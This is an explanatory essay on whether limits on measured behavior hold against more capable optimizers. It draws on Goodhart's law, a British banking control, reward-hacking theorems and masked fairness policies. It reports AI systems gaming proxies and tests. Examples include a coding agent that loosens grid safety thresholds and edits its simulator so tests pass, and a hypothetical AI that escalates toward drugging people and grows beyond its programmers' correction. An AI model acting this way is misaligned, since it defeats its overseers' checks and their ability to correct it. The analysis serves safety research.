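# Whether limits on measured behavior can hold against a more capable optimizer

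## What a constraint on measured behavior is, and what makes an optimizer more capable

A constraint on measured behavior is a limit on a number computed from what a system does. A lender may have to keep the approval rates of two groups of applicants within a few percentage points of each other. An AI developer may have to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one test in a thousand. Such limits appear in discrimination law, banking regulation, robot training and the release policies of AI companies. They are appealing because anyone with the records can check them without understanding how the system reaches its decisions.

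A limit on measured behavior applies to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm such as discrimination or deception. The system under the limit usually comes from an optimizer, a process that searches for behavior that scores high on some objective. Training algorithms and profit-seeking firms are both optimizers. People choose the limit after watching optimizers of a certain skill, so it may not prevent the harm once optimizers get better. Central bankers encountered this problem well before computer scientists did.

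### The problem in symbols

Let Π be a set of policies, where a policy π is a rule, possibly random, that fixes what the system does in each situation. The optimizer's problem is:

maximize R(π) over all π in Π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

R is the objective, C the measured statistic and d the limit. The policies that satisfy the limit form the feasible set. People care about a further quantity, the harm H(π), and H appears nowhere in the problem that the optimizer solves. It comes in only through the hope that a low C goes with a low H. Typical choices of C are:

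- the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, or between the groups who see a housing advertisement, as in Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department;
- the average safety cost of a robot's runs, for instance collisions per hour;
- the distance between the policy and a trusted baseline, often in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another on average;
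- the share of cases in a test suite in which a language model misbehaves.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) states the problem in almost this form for language models. The optimizer maximizes an evaluator's score over the policies it can reach within a budget of samples, training or prompt length, while staying within a set KL divergence of the original model. Loosening the divergence limit can never lower the best attainable score, because every policy that satisfied the old limit also satisfies the new one, but the quality of the work itself may still fall. In one production system Wahi describes, an automated prompt revision raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% because it had picked up vocabulary that the AI judge scored higher. The revision would have met a required pass rate of 75%, even though it did not change the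 system's precision at finding defects, its actual job.

### Limits on outputs and limits on rules

All four statistics in the list give output-level constraints, which restrict a number computed from behavior. A rule-level constraint restricts how the system makes decisions, for example by limiting which inputs it may use or which actions it can take.

Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, use a university's admissions model to contrast limits on a model's outputs with limits on its decision rule. The university may admit people at different rates in different departments, but a protected attribute such as sex may affect admission only through the department a person applies to. An auditor who sees only the decisions can compare the groups within every department, or can average those differences into one figure and limit that. The average is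 much easier to test because the sample it needs does not depend on the number of departments, whereas a department-by-department test splits the data into ever smaller pieces. Both tests use only the model's outputs, while a rule-level limit would stop the model from using the attribute directly. Yang and colleagues favor rule-level enforcement because an optimizer can satisfy the limit on the average exactly while treating the groups unequally within departments.

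Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. Developers want consequentialist objectives because they can reward results that nobody yet knows how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer. But these objectives can also reward strategies that nobody has thought to forbid. Adding an output-level constraint rules out only the strategies that show up in the one number it limits.

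Rule-level limits are not always better. Wahi separates limits on an artifact, such as the number of edits to a prompt, from limits on the resulting behavior, and points out that a one-line instruction can change behavior a great deal while a long addition may barely change it. A ban on one input likewise does little if other inputs reveal the same information. But a well-placed rule can remove an option altogether. For example, an AI agent with no access to the stored answers of its own evaluation cannot copy them, however capable it is.

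### Three senses of "more capable"

The phrase "more capable optimizer" covers three changes that affect a constraint differently. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varies all of them in simulations. It defines optimization power as the effective search space of policies open to an agent, and changes it through model size, training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. The agents maximized flawed objectives with no explicit constraint, so the results apply to constraints only by analogy, but the ways of adding capability carry over directly.

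An optimizer can become more capable by finding higher-scoring policies in the same fixed set Π. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Riverraid with an objective that gave too little weight to smooth movement. At first, more training improved both the score and the performance they wanted. Further training raised the score but hurt that performance, even though nothing new had become possible in the game. A harmful policy can go unused in the feasible set for a long time because no search has found it.

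**More available actions** enlarge the policy set Π itself. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded a car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. As they made the steps finer, the score stayed roughly constant and true performance fell. Wahi states that the worst-case gap between score and true reward is at least as large in a set of policies as in any subset of it. The same holds for worst-case harm within a feasible set. But this result only concerns which policies exist, and a search over the larger set may well miss a policy that a more structured method finds quickly in the smaller one.

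An optimizer can become more capable by learning more about its surroundings or about the measurement. In an epidemic simulation, Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, which gave the policy-making agent better information about infections. The agent then reached a similar score but a slightly lower true reward. Knowledge of the measurement can do more damage. If an auditor computes C from test cases and the optimizer can tell them from real ones, a policy can behave perfectly in the tests and arbitrarily badly elsewhere, so C carries no information about H. One could treat this as a special case of a larger Π, since a policy that responds to an extra signal is a new policy, but the remedies differ. An auditor can try to hide which cases count, but this does nothing about a harmful action that the statistic would not record anyway.

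Real improvements usually mix these. A larger neural network can represent more policies and often searches better too. The clearest case in Pan and colleagues' experiments involves cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes and used average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks steered the controlled car into the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway then no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car stayed on the ramp. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain model size, so an engineer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little reason to distrust average speed. Across nine flawed objectives, true reward fell in five as models grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

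Marklund and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. They call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless and fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an equally arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it. Under the conditions of their model, simple or random behavior is safe and the danger comes from competence. A constraint can therefore pass every trial on weak systems just because those systems cannot do much harm with or without it.

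### What it means for a constraint to survive

Write π_κ for the policy that an optimizer of capability κ chooses under the constraint. The constraint survives if people can name a bound B in advance such that

H(π_κ) ≤ B for every κ

B may depend on the limit d, but it may not grow with κ. This requirement follows what Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call robustness to scaling up in *Embedded Agency*. A system has this property if it keeps behaving well as it gets better at optimizing. To check for it, they suggest imagining that the system really did maximize its objective and asking what would happen.

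The definition doesn't require a limit to permit useful work, so a limit so strict that the system can do nothing holds trivially. A limit that does permit useful work can hold in two ways. Either the feasible set contains no policy with harm above B, in which case the optimizer's aims don't matter, or it contains some such policies but the optimizer never does better by choosing them.

Pessimism about whether such limits survive is commonly known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist then working at Britain's central bank, presented a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976, identifies it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart was referring to a regularity that linked the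 quantity of money to incomes and interest rates. It had looked stable in British data up to 1970 and broke down within a couple of years, after officials had begun to rely on it.

Goodhart's law is an incomplete guide to constraints because it states that measures tend to fail under optimization, but not when. Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind it. Selecting for extreme values of an imperfect measure also selects for noise (regressional). Strong optimization can reach a range where the measure no longer correlates with the goal (extremal). Changing the measure may not change the goal if the correlation between them doesn't come from the measure affecting the goal (causal). Other agents may manipulate the measure (adversarial). Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, these mechanisms tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal,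 adversarial.

In the same decade, a British control that bankers nicknamed the corset penalized any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. The Bank of England describes the control in a March 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*. In the control's third period of operation, from June 1978 to June 1980, the allowed growth settled at 1% a month. A bank that exceeded it had to deposit money with the Bank of England without interest, on a scale that rose to half of the excess.

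Banks could also arrange credit by guaranteeing a short-term bill that a company issued and an investor outside the banking system bought. For the investor, the bill was nearly equivalent to a certificate of deposit. For the bank, the guarantee was only a contingent liability, so it stayed off the balance sheet and out of the statistic. Investors outside the banking system held £150 million of these bills in early 1978, £710 million by the third quarter of that year and nearly £2,700 million by the second quarter of 1980. Their holdings fell below £500 million after the corset ended. The Bank of England is cautious about attributing effects to the corset, because each use of it came with other economic measures and nobody can know how credit would have grown without it. Still, the fall after abolition is hard to explain unless the bills were largely a substitute for deposits.

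### A worked example

A small model isolates the mechanism. Let the harm be a + b, where a and b are two non-negative amounts of harmful activity. An auditor measures only a and limits it to 1. The optimizer gains from both kinds of activity, but b is harder to carry out, so it maximizes

a + b − kb − b²/20

The number k is the difficulty of the unmeasured route, and it is smaller for more capable optimizers. The squared term makes each additional unit of b harder than the last.

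Since a only adds to the objective, the optimizer sets a = 1, the most the limit allows. The marginal gain from increasing b is 1 − k − b/10. If k is 1 or more, that gain is never positive, so the optimizer sets b = 0. Otherwise it increases b until the gain reaches zero, at b = 10(1 − k).

| Difficulty k | Measured activity a | Unmeasured activity b | Harm a + b | Optimizer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
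| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 5.05 |

The statistic stays at its limit of 1 in every row while the harm rises tenfold. An auditor who records *a* each year would find no violation. Tightening the limit helps little. At k = 0.1, even forbidding *a* entirely only lowers the harm from 10 to 9.

Harm in this version cannot exceed 11, even at k = 0. The squared cost accounts for 10 of that maximum, and the limit on a for only 1. A more capable optimizer might also reduce the squared cost. If that cost is b²/(2m) instead of b²/20, the optimizer picks b = m(1 − k) whenever k is below 1, so harm grows without bound as m increases. The constraint then fails the definition of survival for every choice of B.

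The limit on *a* does not shift anything into *b* here, because the optimizer would choose the same *b* without it. The British banks did shift business from one channel to the other, a stronger effect that theorems on objectives with omitted variables address.

### Three conditions, and what happens without each

In the example, harm rises with capability because three necessary conditions hold: the optimizer gains from b, the statistic does not record b, and greater capability makes b easier.

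Suppose the optimizer gains nothing from b, so that it maximizes a − kb − b²/20. Then b = 0 at every k, and harm stays at 1 however capable the optimizer becomes. Pan and colleagues found a similar result in another version of Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for surviving long and shooting little. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more of the points that served as the true reward, although a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned them the survival reward. The corset's second period, from November 1976 to August 1977, is also similar. Demand for credit was weak, the banks left much of the available slack unused, and the outside bills never passed £430 million.

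Now let the optimizer keep its gain from b, but have the auditor limit a + b to 1. When k is positive, a unit of a always gains the optimizer more than a unit of b, so it picks a = 1 and b = 0, and harm is 1 at every level of capability. In practice, it is hard to know whether the sum is complete. The Bank of England considered counting the guaranteed bills but concluded that this would not have solved the problem, because less measurable channels might have grown faster. Companies could have lent to one another directly, or large firms could have issued bills without a bank's guarantee. Once the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, business could also move to banks abroad.

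Finally, k may stay constant while the optimizer improves in other respects. Harm then stays at 1 when k = 1.2 and at 6 when k = 0.5. A harm of 6 is six times what the limit appears to allow, but it does not get worse, so whether the constraint survives depends on whether people can accept that bound. For a fixed consequentialist objective, Marklund and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe requires restricting capability, and that the right amount of restriction also yields valuable outcomes. In banking, the cost of the unmeasured route fell over time, because parallel markets take time to set up and learn to use. The Bank of England therefore thought a temporary control might have a real effect, and noted the argument that direct controls have to change every few years to work at all.

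## Why stronger optimization pushes harm into what is not measured

The Bank of England limited one channel of credit, and business moved to a close substitute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, describes the same pattern for AI systems in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an optimizer's best plan is X, and its designers exclude X with a penalty or ban. The next-best plan is often the one most similar to X that the restriction does not cover.

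In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, defined over the states of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers add computing power, the AI can conceive of more plans and starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize the other prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing a drug that is not on the list. They penalize forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. After the programmers penalize persuading people to use drugs, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. It keeps getting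 smarter until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In round i, the AI has objective U_i, and the programmers devise a penalty P_i after seeing its plan. The next objective is U_{i+1} = U_i − P_i. Each penalty works on the optimizer the programmers wrote it for. The problem returns when the set of available policies grows, because U_{i+1} still rewards everything that U_i rewarded outside the penalized category.

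Arbital lists three preconditions. The system has to be searching for whatever achieves a goal, so that blocking X leads it to something else with the same effect. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of X. And the designers must lack an exact criterion for what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because if an agent must avoid the center square, a person can check every other square and confirm that none of them is the center under another description. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly, even though nobody can list all the good moves. Most real domains meet all three. The single word "poisonous," for example, covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary.

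This argument is informal. It gives a reason to expect another bad strategy after each patch, but it doesn't establish how bad that strategy will be or how often the pattern will occur. Three sets of theorems make parts of the argument precise.

### Omitted attributes under a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as L attributes that people care about. Each attribute has a minimum, and people's utility U rises with every attribute. A shared resource budget limits the attributes, so beyond some point an optimizer can raise one only by lowering another. The designers give the optimizer a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

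Their first theorem is that if the optimizer converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose the optimizer has converged with some omitted attribute k still above its minimum. Lowering k slightly frees part of the budget, which the optimizer can spend on an attribute that the proxy does include. This raises the proxy score, so the optimizer had not converged. The proof works even if the optimizer gains nothing from lowering k except the resources it frees.

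Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy, since these are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. The optimizer then passes through states like these:

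| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the optimization. It then gets worse because each additional unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the last, while what it displaces remains just as valuable.

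Utility in this table cannot fall far, because the attributes stop at zero. A second theorem gives conditions for unlimited losses. It applies when, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Complete optimization of any such proxy then drives utility below any given level. Loosely, the first condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in the table can produce this condition if they continue without limit.

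The theorem also shows that without the condition, some proxies can be optimized to the limit without this guaranteed loss. If two attributes always trade one for one, both in the budget and in people's utility, an optimizer that wastes nothing can convert one into the other forever and leave utility unchanged. The result also depends on every attribute competing for the same budget. An optimizer gains nothing by reducing an omitted attribute if preserving it uses none of the budget.

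### Policies that choose at random

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy can mislead, without assuming a budget. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of available policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never lower the true reward, whatever route the optimizer takes.

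They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and leaves out the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because none of the eight possible sets of rooms scores higher than another set that is worth more.

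That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to choose at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so the worse policy now gets the higher proxy score.

For the set of all stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward points in some direction in the space of visit frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and an optimizer can make that change from any policy with room to move in every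 direction. The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains such a policy and all its near neighbors, so it still applies when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

With a finite set of policies, small steps in every direction are no longer possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. They find one by gradually rotating the true reward toward a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way. A pair must tie before its order flips, and the reward at that point no longer distinguishes the two policies but has not reversed the order of any pair. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists. The proxy a designer has written may still be hackable, as with the robot rewarded only for the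 attic.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The theorem on hackability gives no idea of how large the damage is. Marklund and colleagues address catastrophic damage, and they measure the designer's task in bits. Let r* be the designer's true reward and r̂ the objective that the agent receives. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits that r̂ reveals about r*. It is also a lower limit on the length of any fixed-length message, such as a file of human judgments, from which someone could build r̂. For an agent that fully maximizes r̂ to score at least a safety threshold V† on average, they prove that

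I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

Here ε is roughly the true reward that results when a very capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective, calculated as the mean of that reward plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. It is large when arbitrary objectives lead to far worse results than the threshold allows. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

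The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In the simple case that Marklund and colleagues work through, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups and only one group turns out to be reachable. The objective therefore has to rank a safe outcome at the top of every group, which requires separate bits for each one.

The size of the bound depends on the values assumed. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a feasible amount. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one complete future might take terabytes, and the objective might need to cover millions or billions of alternatives. If a fair share of futures are safe, however, picking out a safe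 one takes far fewer bits than describing it in full. Their conclusion that the required information is prohibitive therefore depends on a judgment that safe futures are extremely rare among those a superhuman agent might aim for.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share one reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the probability of reaching some member of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. However, if an agent can usually reach some member of a group but can rarely reach a particular member, p rises and the bound shrinks. The theorem does not cover objectives that the designer updates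 while the agent is running, which matters for whether patching can ever end.

Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, supports their claim that a suitably limited agent can be useful. The agent maximizes λ times its objective, minus its KL divergence from a baseline, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. The baseline mixes the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. However few bits the designer can supply to specify the objective, there is an objective within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent beats the baseline on average.

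To prove it, Marklund and colleagues build an objective by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. At λ = 0 the agent follows the baseline. As λ begins to rise, true performance improves at a rate proportional to how much the baseline policies differ in true value. If some of them are better than others, even a very noisy objective favors the better ones more often than not. This argument covers only the first small increase in λ, so the guaranteed gain may be tiny, and it does not show where a designer should stop.

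### Which results apply to constraints

All of these theorems concern an agent that maximizes a flawed objective. A constraint instead leaves the objective unchanged and rules out some policies.

For a ban on particular outcomes, this makes little difference. Suppose a power company forbids its software agent to cause a blackout. The company could get the same effect by subtracting a large penalty from the objective whenever a blackout occurs. If there are finitely many policies and at least one never causes a blackout, a large enough penalty rules out all those that might. The ban is then part of r̂, so the information bound of Marklund and colleagues applies to it. Each further ban adds some bits, and the question is whether a list of bans can ever provide enough.

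A limit on a statistic of many cases can behave differently. Suppose a delivery robot chooses on each trip between a slow route, with reward 0 and risk 0, and a fast route, with reward 1 and risk 1. If its average risk may not exceed 0.3, the best permitted policy takes the fast route on 30% of trips. If the limit is replaced with a penalty of λ per unit of risk, the fast route is worth 1 − λ. The robot then always takes the fast route when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, including those that break the limit, so no value of λ makes the 30% policy the single best choice.

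*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example with a curved objective, in which every penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays much further within it than necessary.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes the usual formal model of such problems, in which one reward sets the objective and further rewards restrict what policies can do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider one such arrangement, which ranks policies that meet a threshold on one reward above those that don't, ranks the first group by a second reward, and ranks the rest by how close they come to the threshold. They prove that no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce this ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy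 meets the threshold.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If it only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, similarly conclude that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express a broader class of goals that includes constrained problems.

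Whether the information bound extends to limits on averages depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a single loan decision, a limit on approval rates constrains a statistic over many outcomes. But the designer can directly penalize approval rates that differ by more than five points if an outcome is the whole record of a year's decisions, because the difference is then a property of one outcome. Marklund and colleagues define an outcome broadly, as an entire sequence of future observations. Their theorem can therefore cover an audit of the actual record, but not a limit on expected rates across all the records that might have occurred.

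Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's swap argument applies directly. Suppose the recommender must keep content diversity at 5 or above. At any settled state with well-being above its minimum, the optimizer can still lower well-being and use the freed resources to increase revenue. Diversity doesn't change, so the constraint remains satisfied. The same proof holds for every attribute that is in neither the proxy nor the constraint.

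The constraint on diversity also shifts some of the loss onto well-being. When the proxy score reaches 12, revenue and quality together use at least 72 of the 100 units in the budget. Without the constraint, diversity and well-being can split the remaining 28 units and reach about 3.7 each. With the constraint, diversity takes up 25 units, so well-being can be no higher than about 1.7, and total utility is 18.7 instead of 19.5. If the optimizer fully maximizes the proxy, well-being ends at zero in either case, but the constraint raises total utility from 14.1 to 17.2. In this example, the constraint therefore helps total utility most against the strongest optimizer, though it does not improve well-being.

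The theorem on hackability also applies inside many feasible sets. It requires only that the set contain some policy together with all sufficiently similar policies. This holds if the limit has slack, meaning that some policy satisfies it with room to spare, and the statistic changes smoothly with the policy. If expected harm is treated as a negative reward, the theorem implies that the feasible set contains two policies where the higher-scoring one does more harm, unless the optimizer's objective ranks policies exactly by how little harm they do, or either the objective or expected harm is constant. The theorem does not establish how much more harm that policy does, so the harm may still stay below an acceptable bound.

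Exact requirements leave no slack and can work better than limits. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy minus three times a measured cost. The proxy and the true reward then rank policies with exactly the same cost in the same order. A constraint can therefore correct a proxy completely, but only if it holds constant what the proxy left out.

### A guarantee that does not depend on skill

There is also a result in the opposite direction, and its proof takes one line. Suppose the statistic C and the harm H, in the same units, differ by at most e for every available policy:

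|C(π) − H(π)| ≤ e for every π in Π

Then any policy with C(π) ≤ d has H(π) ≤ C(π) + e ≤ d + e. This bound doesn't depend on the optimizer's objective or skill, so the constraint holds with B = d + e even for a perfect optimizer with hostile aims. Safety requires only half of the condition, that harm not exceed the statistic by more than e. A statistic that exaggerates harm only reduces usefulness.

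In the earlier model with activities a and b, harm exceeds the statistic by exactly b. If a physical limit kept b at or below 2, harm could never exceed 3, however easy the unmeasured activity became.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) cite research on planning under uncertainty that uses such a condition, requiring the proxy reward to differ from the true reward by at most a constant c in every state and for every action. They mention it as an alternative to the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which they consider far too restrictive. Limiting the error at each step also limits the error of a whole policy, but errors accumulate. If each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the total error can reach c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1, a hundred times the limit for a single step.

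The difficulty lies in the words "for every available policy". If an auditor draws 1,000 policies at random, measures C and H for each, and never finds a gap larger than e, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of policies drawn the same way have a larger gap. Among a million policies, that still allows about 3,000 exceptions, with gaps of any size. An optimizer also selects policies by its own objective rather than at random. If it keeps the 1,000 that score highest, all of them could be exceptions, and it will tend to favor exceptions whenever hidden harm raises their scores.

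Testing policies from earlier training has the same weakness, since it covers only policies that a weaker search found. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly argues that many more models fit any finite sample of training data than behave correctly everywhere. Its example is a vision model that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails to recognize an insect against an unusual background. More tests narrow the range of undetected errors but cannot establish a bound for cases that differ in kind from all those tested.

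A sound guarantee can fail when new actions become available. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that works for an electricity provider and whose objective measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. It also modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

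A limit on outages would fail in the same way. While the agent can only schedule repairs, the number of outages might track the danger to the grid to within some e. If the agent may also edit the thresholds, Π includes new policies for which nobody has checked the gap between outages and danger. The old bound then no longer gives any assurance, even if the limit and the agent's skill stay the same.

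This gives a more exact reason for the Arbital entry's recommendation that AI systems work within categories of approved strategies rather than use any strategy that isn't banned. A fixed list of approved actions keeps the domain of the guarantee fixed, so people can check the gap once. With a list of bans, the domain grows whenever the optimizer finds a new strategy. However, a system limited to approved actions can't use a good strategy that nobody thought to approve.

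### Imperfect optimizers and ordinary omissions

One objection to these theorems is that they assume the worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer eventually reaches the best possible proxy score. Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, however obscure. They admit that this definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. The definition also treats a policy that scores badly on the proxy but does well on the true objective the same as the reverse. A proxy for washing dishes is therefore technically hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy.

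Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI with human feedback, raised a different doubt in the comments on the Arbital entry. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize X minus an improvised penalty, because the approach looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky guessed that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything at all over a rich space of options. Marklund and colleagues concede part of this point. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and such a model does not explicitly optimize an objective while in use. They leave it to future work to determine whether the model still behaves as if it did.

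Partial optimization often helps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) represents the achievable visit frequencies as a solid with flat faces. The optimizer starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, after which it can only move along that face. For example, if the proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is 2y − x, raising x and y together from zero increases both rewards. But if y cannot exceed 1, the optimizer then raises x alone, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0 by the time x reaches 2.

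Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. Someone has to supply the rule with a limit on how far the directions of the two rewards can differ. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI, because it would take a formal description of what people want. How fast outcomes deteriorate also depends on whether the proxy's errors have heavy tails.

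Maier and colleagues accept that trained models are imperfect optimizers, but they do not find this reassuring. A model's architecture cannot represent every function, its training data are finite, and training stops before reaching the best solution. Limited architecture and unfinished training only keep the model from reaching the optimum of its objective. Finite data change the objective itself, because the model learns to score well on a sample that differs from the world. This adds a second gap to the one between the stated objective and what people want.

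The objection rules out using the theorems as forecasts. They don't predict how soon a particular system will find a harmful route or how much damage it will do there, and the simulations of Pan and colleagues suggest that both vary a great deal from case to case. The objection does much less to defend a constraint as a guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold at every level of capability. An imperfect optimizer can also cause harm. The recommender in the table has lost everything it gained by the time diversity and well-being have fallen to 1, before it reaches the optimum. If a constraint holds only because the current optimizer searches poorly, the people relying on it need to know how well the next one will search.

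## Constraints on averages that hide opposite errors in subgroups

Ordinary software can solve some constrained problems exactly, including the university's admissions problem, so doubts about imperfect optimizers hardly matter for them. When the admissions constraint limits the average difference between two groups, the optimal policy often treats a group worse in one department and better in another. Yang and colleagues call such a policy causally masked.

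Let α(x, p) be the probability that the university admits an applicant from group p, which is 0 or 1, in department x. The gap in a department is α(x, 1) − α(x, 0). A regulator can turn either of the two comparisons described earlier into a requirement:

- stratum by stratum: the gap is zero in every department;
- averaged: the gaps sum to zero after multiplying each by Pr(x), the share of all applicants who apply to department x.

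Every policy that meets the strict requirement also meets the averaged one, but the reverse fails when a positive gap in one department cancels a negative gap in another. (A university that rejected everybody would meet both, so neither guarantees that anyone is better off.)

Suppose the university has to admit a fixed share ρ of its applicants and wants as many of them as possible to graduate. Its problem is a linear program:

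maximize Σ γ(x, p) π(x, p) α(x, p)

subject to Σ π(x, p) α(x, p) = ρ, 0 ≤ α(x, p) ≤ 1, and the regulator's requirement

Here π(x, p) is the share of all applicants who belong to group p and apply to department x, and γ(x, p) is the rate at which they graduate if admitted.

### Two departments

Yang and colleagues work through a case with two departments. Scaled up to 300 applicants, their figures are:

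| Department | Group | Applicants | Graduation rate | Admitted by masked policy | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 180 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

If the university must treat both groups alike within each department, its graduation rate can be at most 1/2. It reaches that rate by admitting only from department A, where half of the students graduate. In department B, 40% of applicants would graduate (20 of the 80 from group 0 and all 20 from group 1).

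A university that openly uses the protected attribute can admit only the 20 applicants from group 1 in department B, all of whom graduate. The gap is then 0 in A and 1 in B. A third of all applicants apply to B, so the average effect is 1/3. An auditor who checks either requirement will find the violation.

The masked policy admits the same 20 people and adds half of group 0 in department A. The gap in A is now −1/2, and two thirds of applicants apply there, so the average effect is

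(2/3) × (−1/2) + (1/3) × 1 = 0

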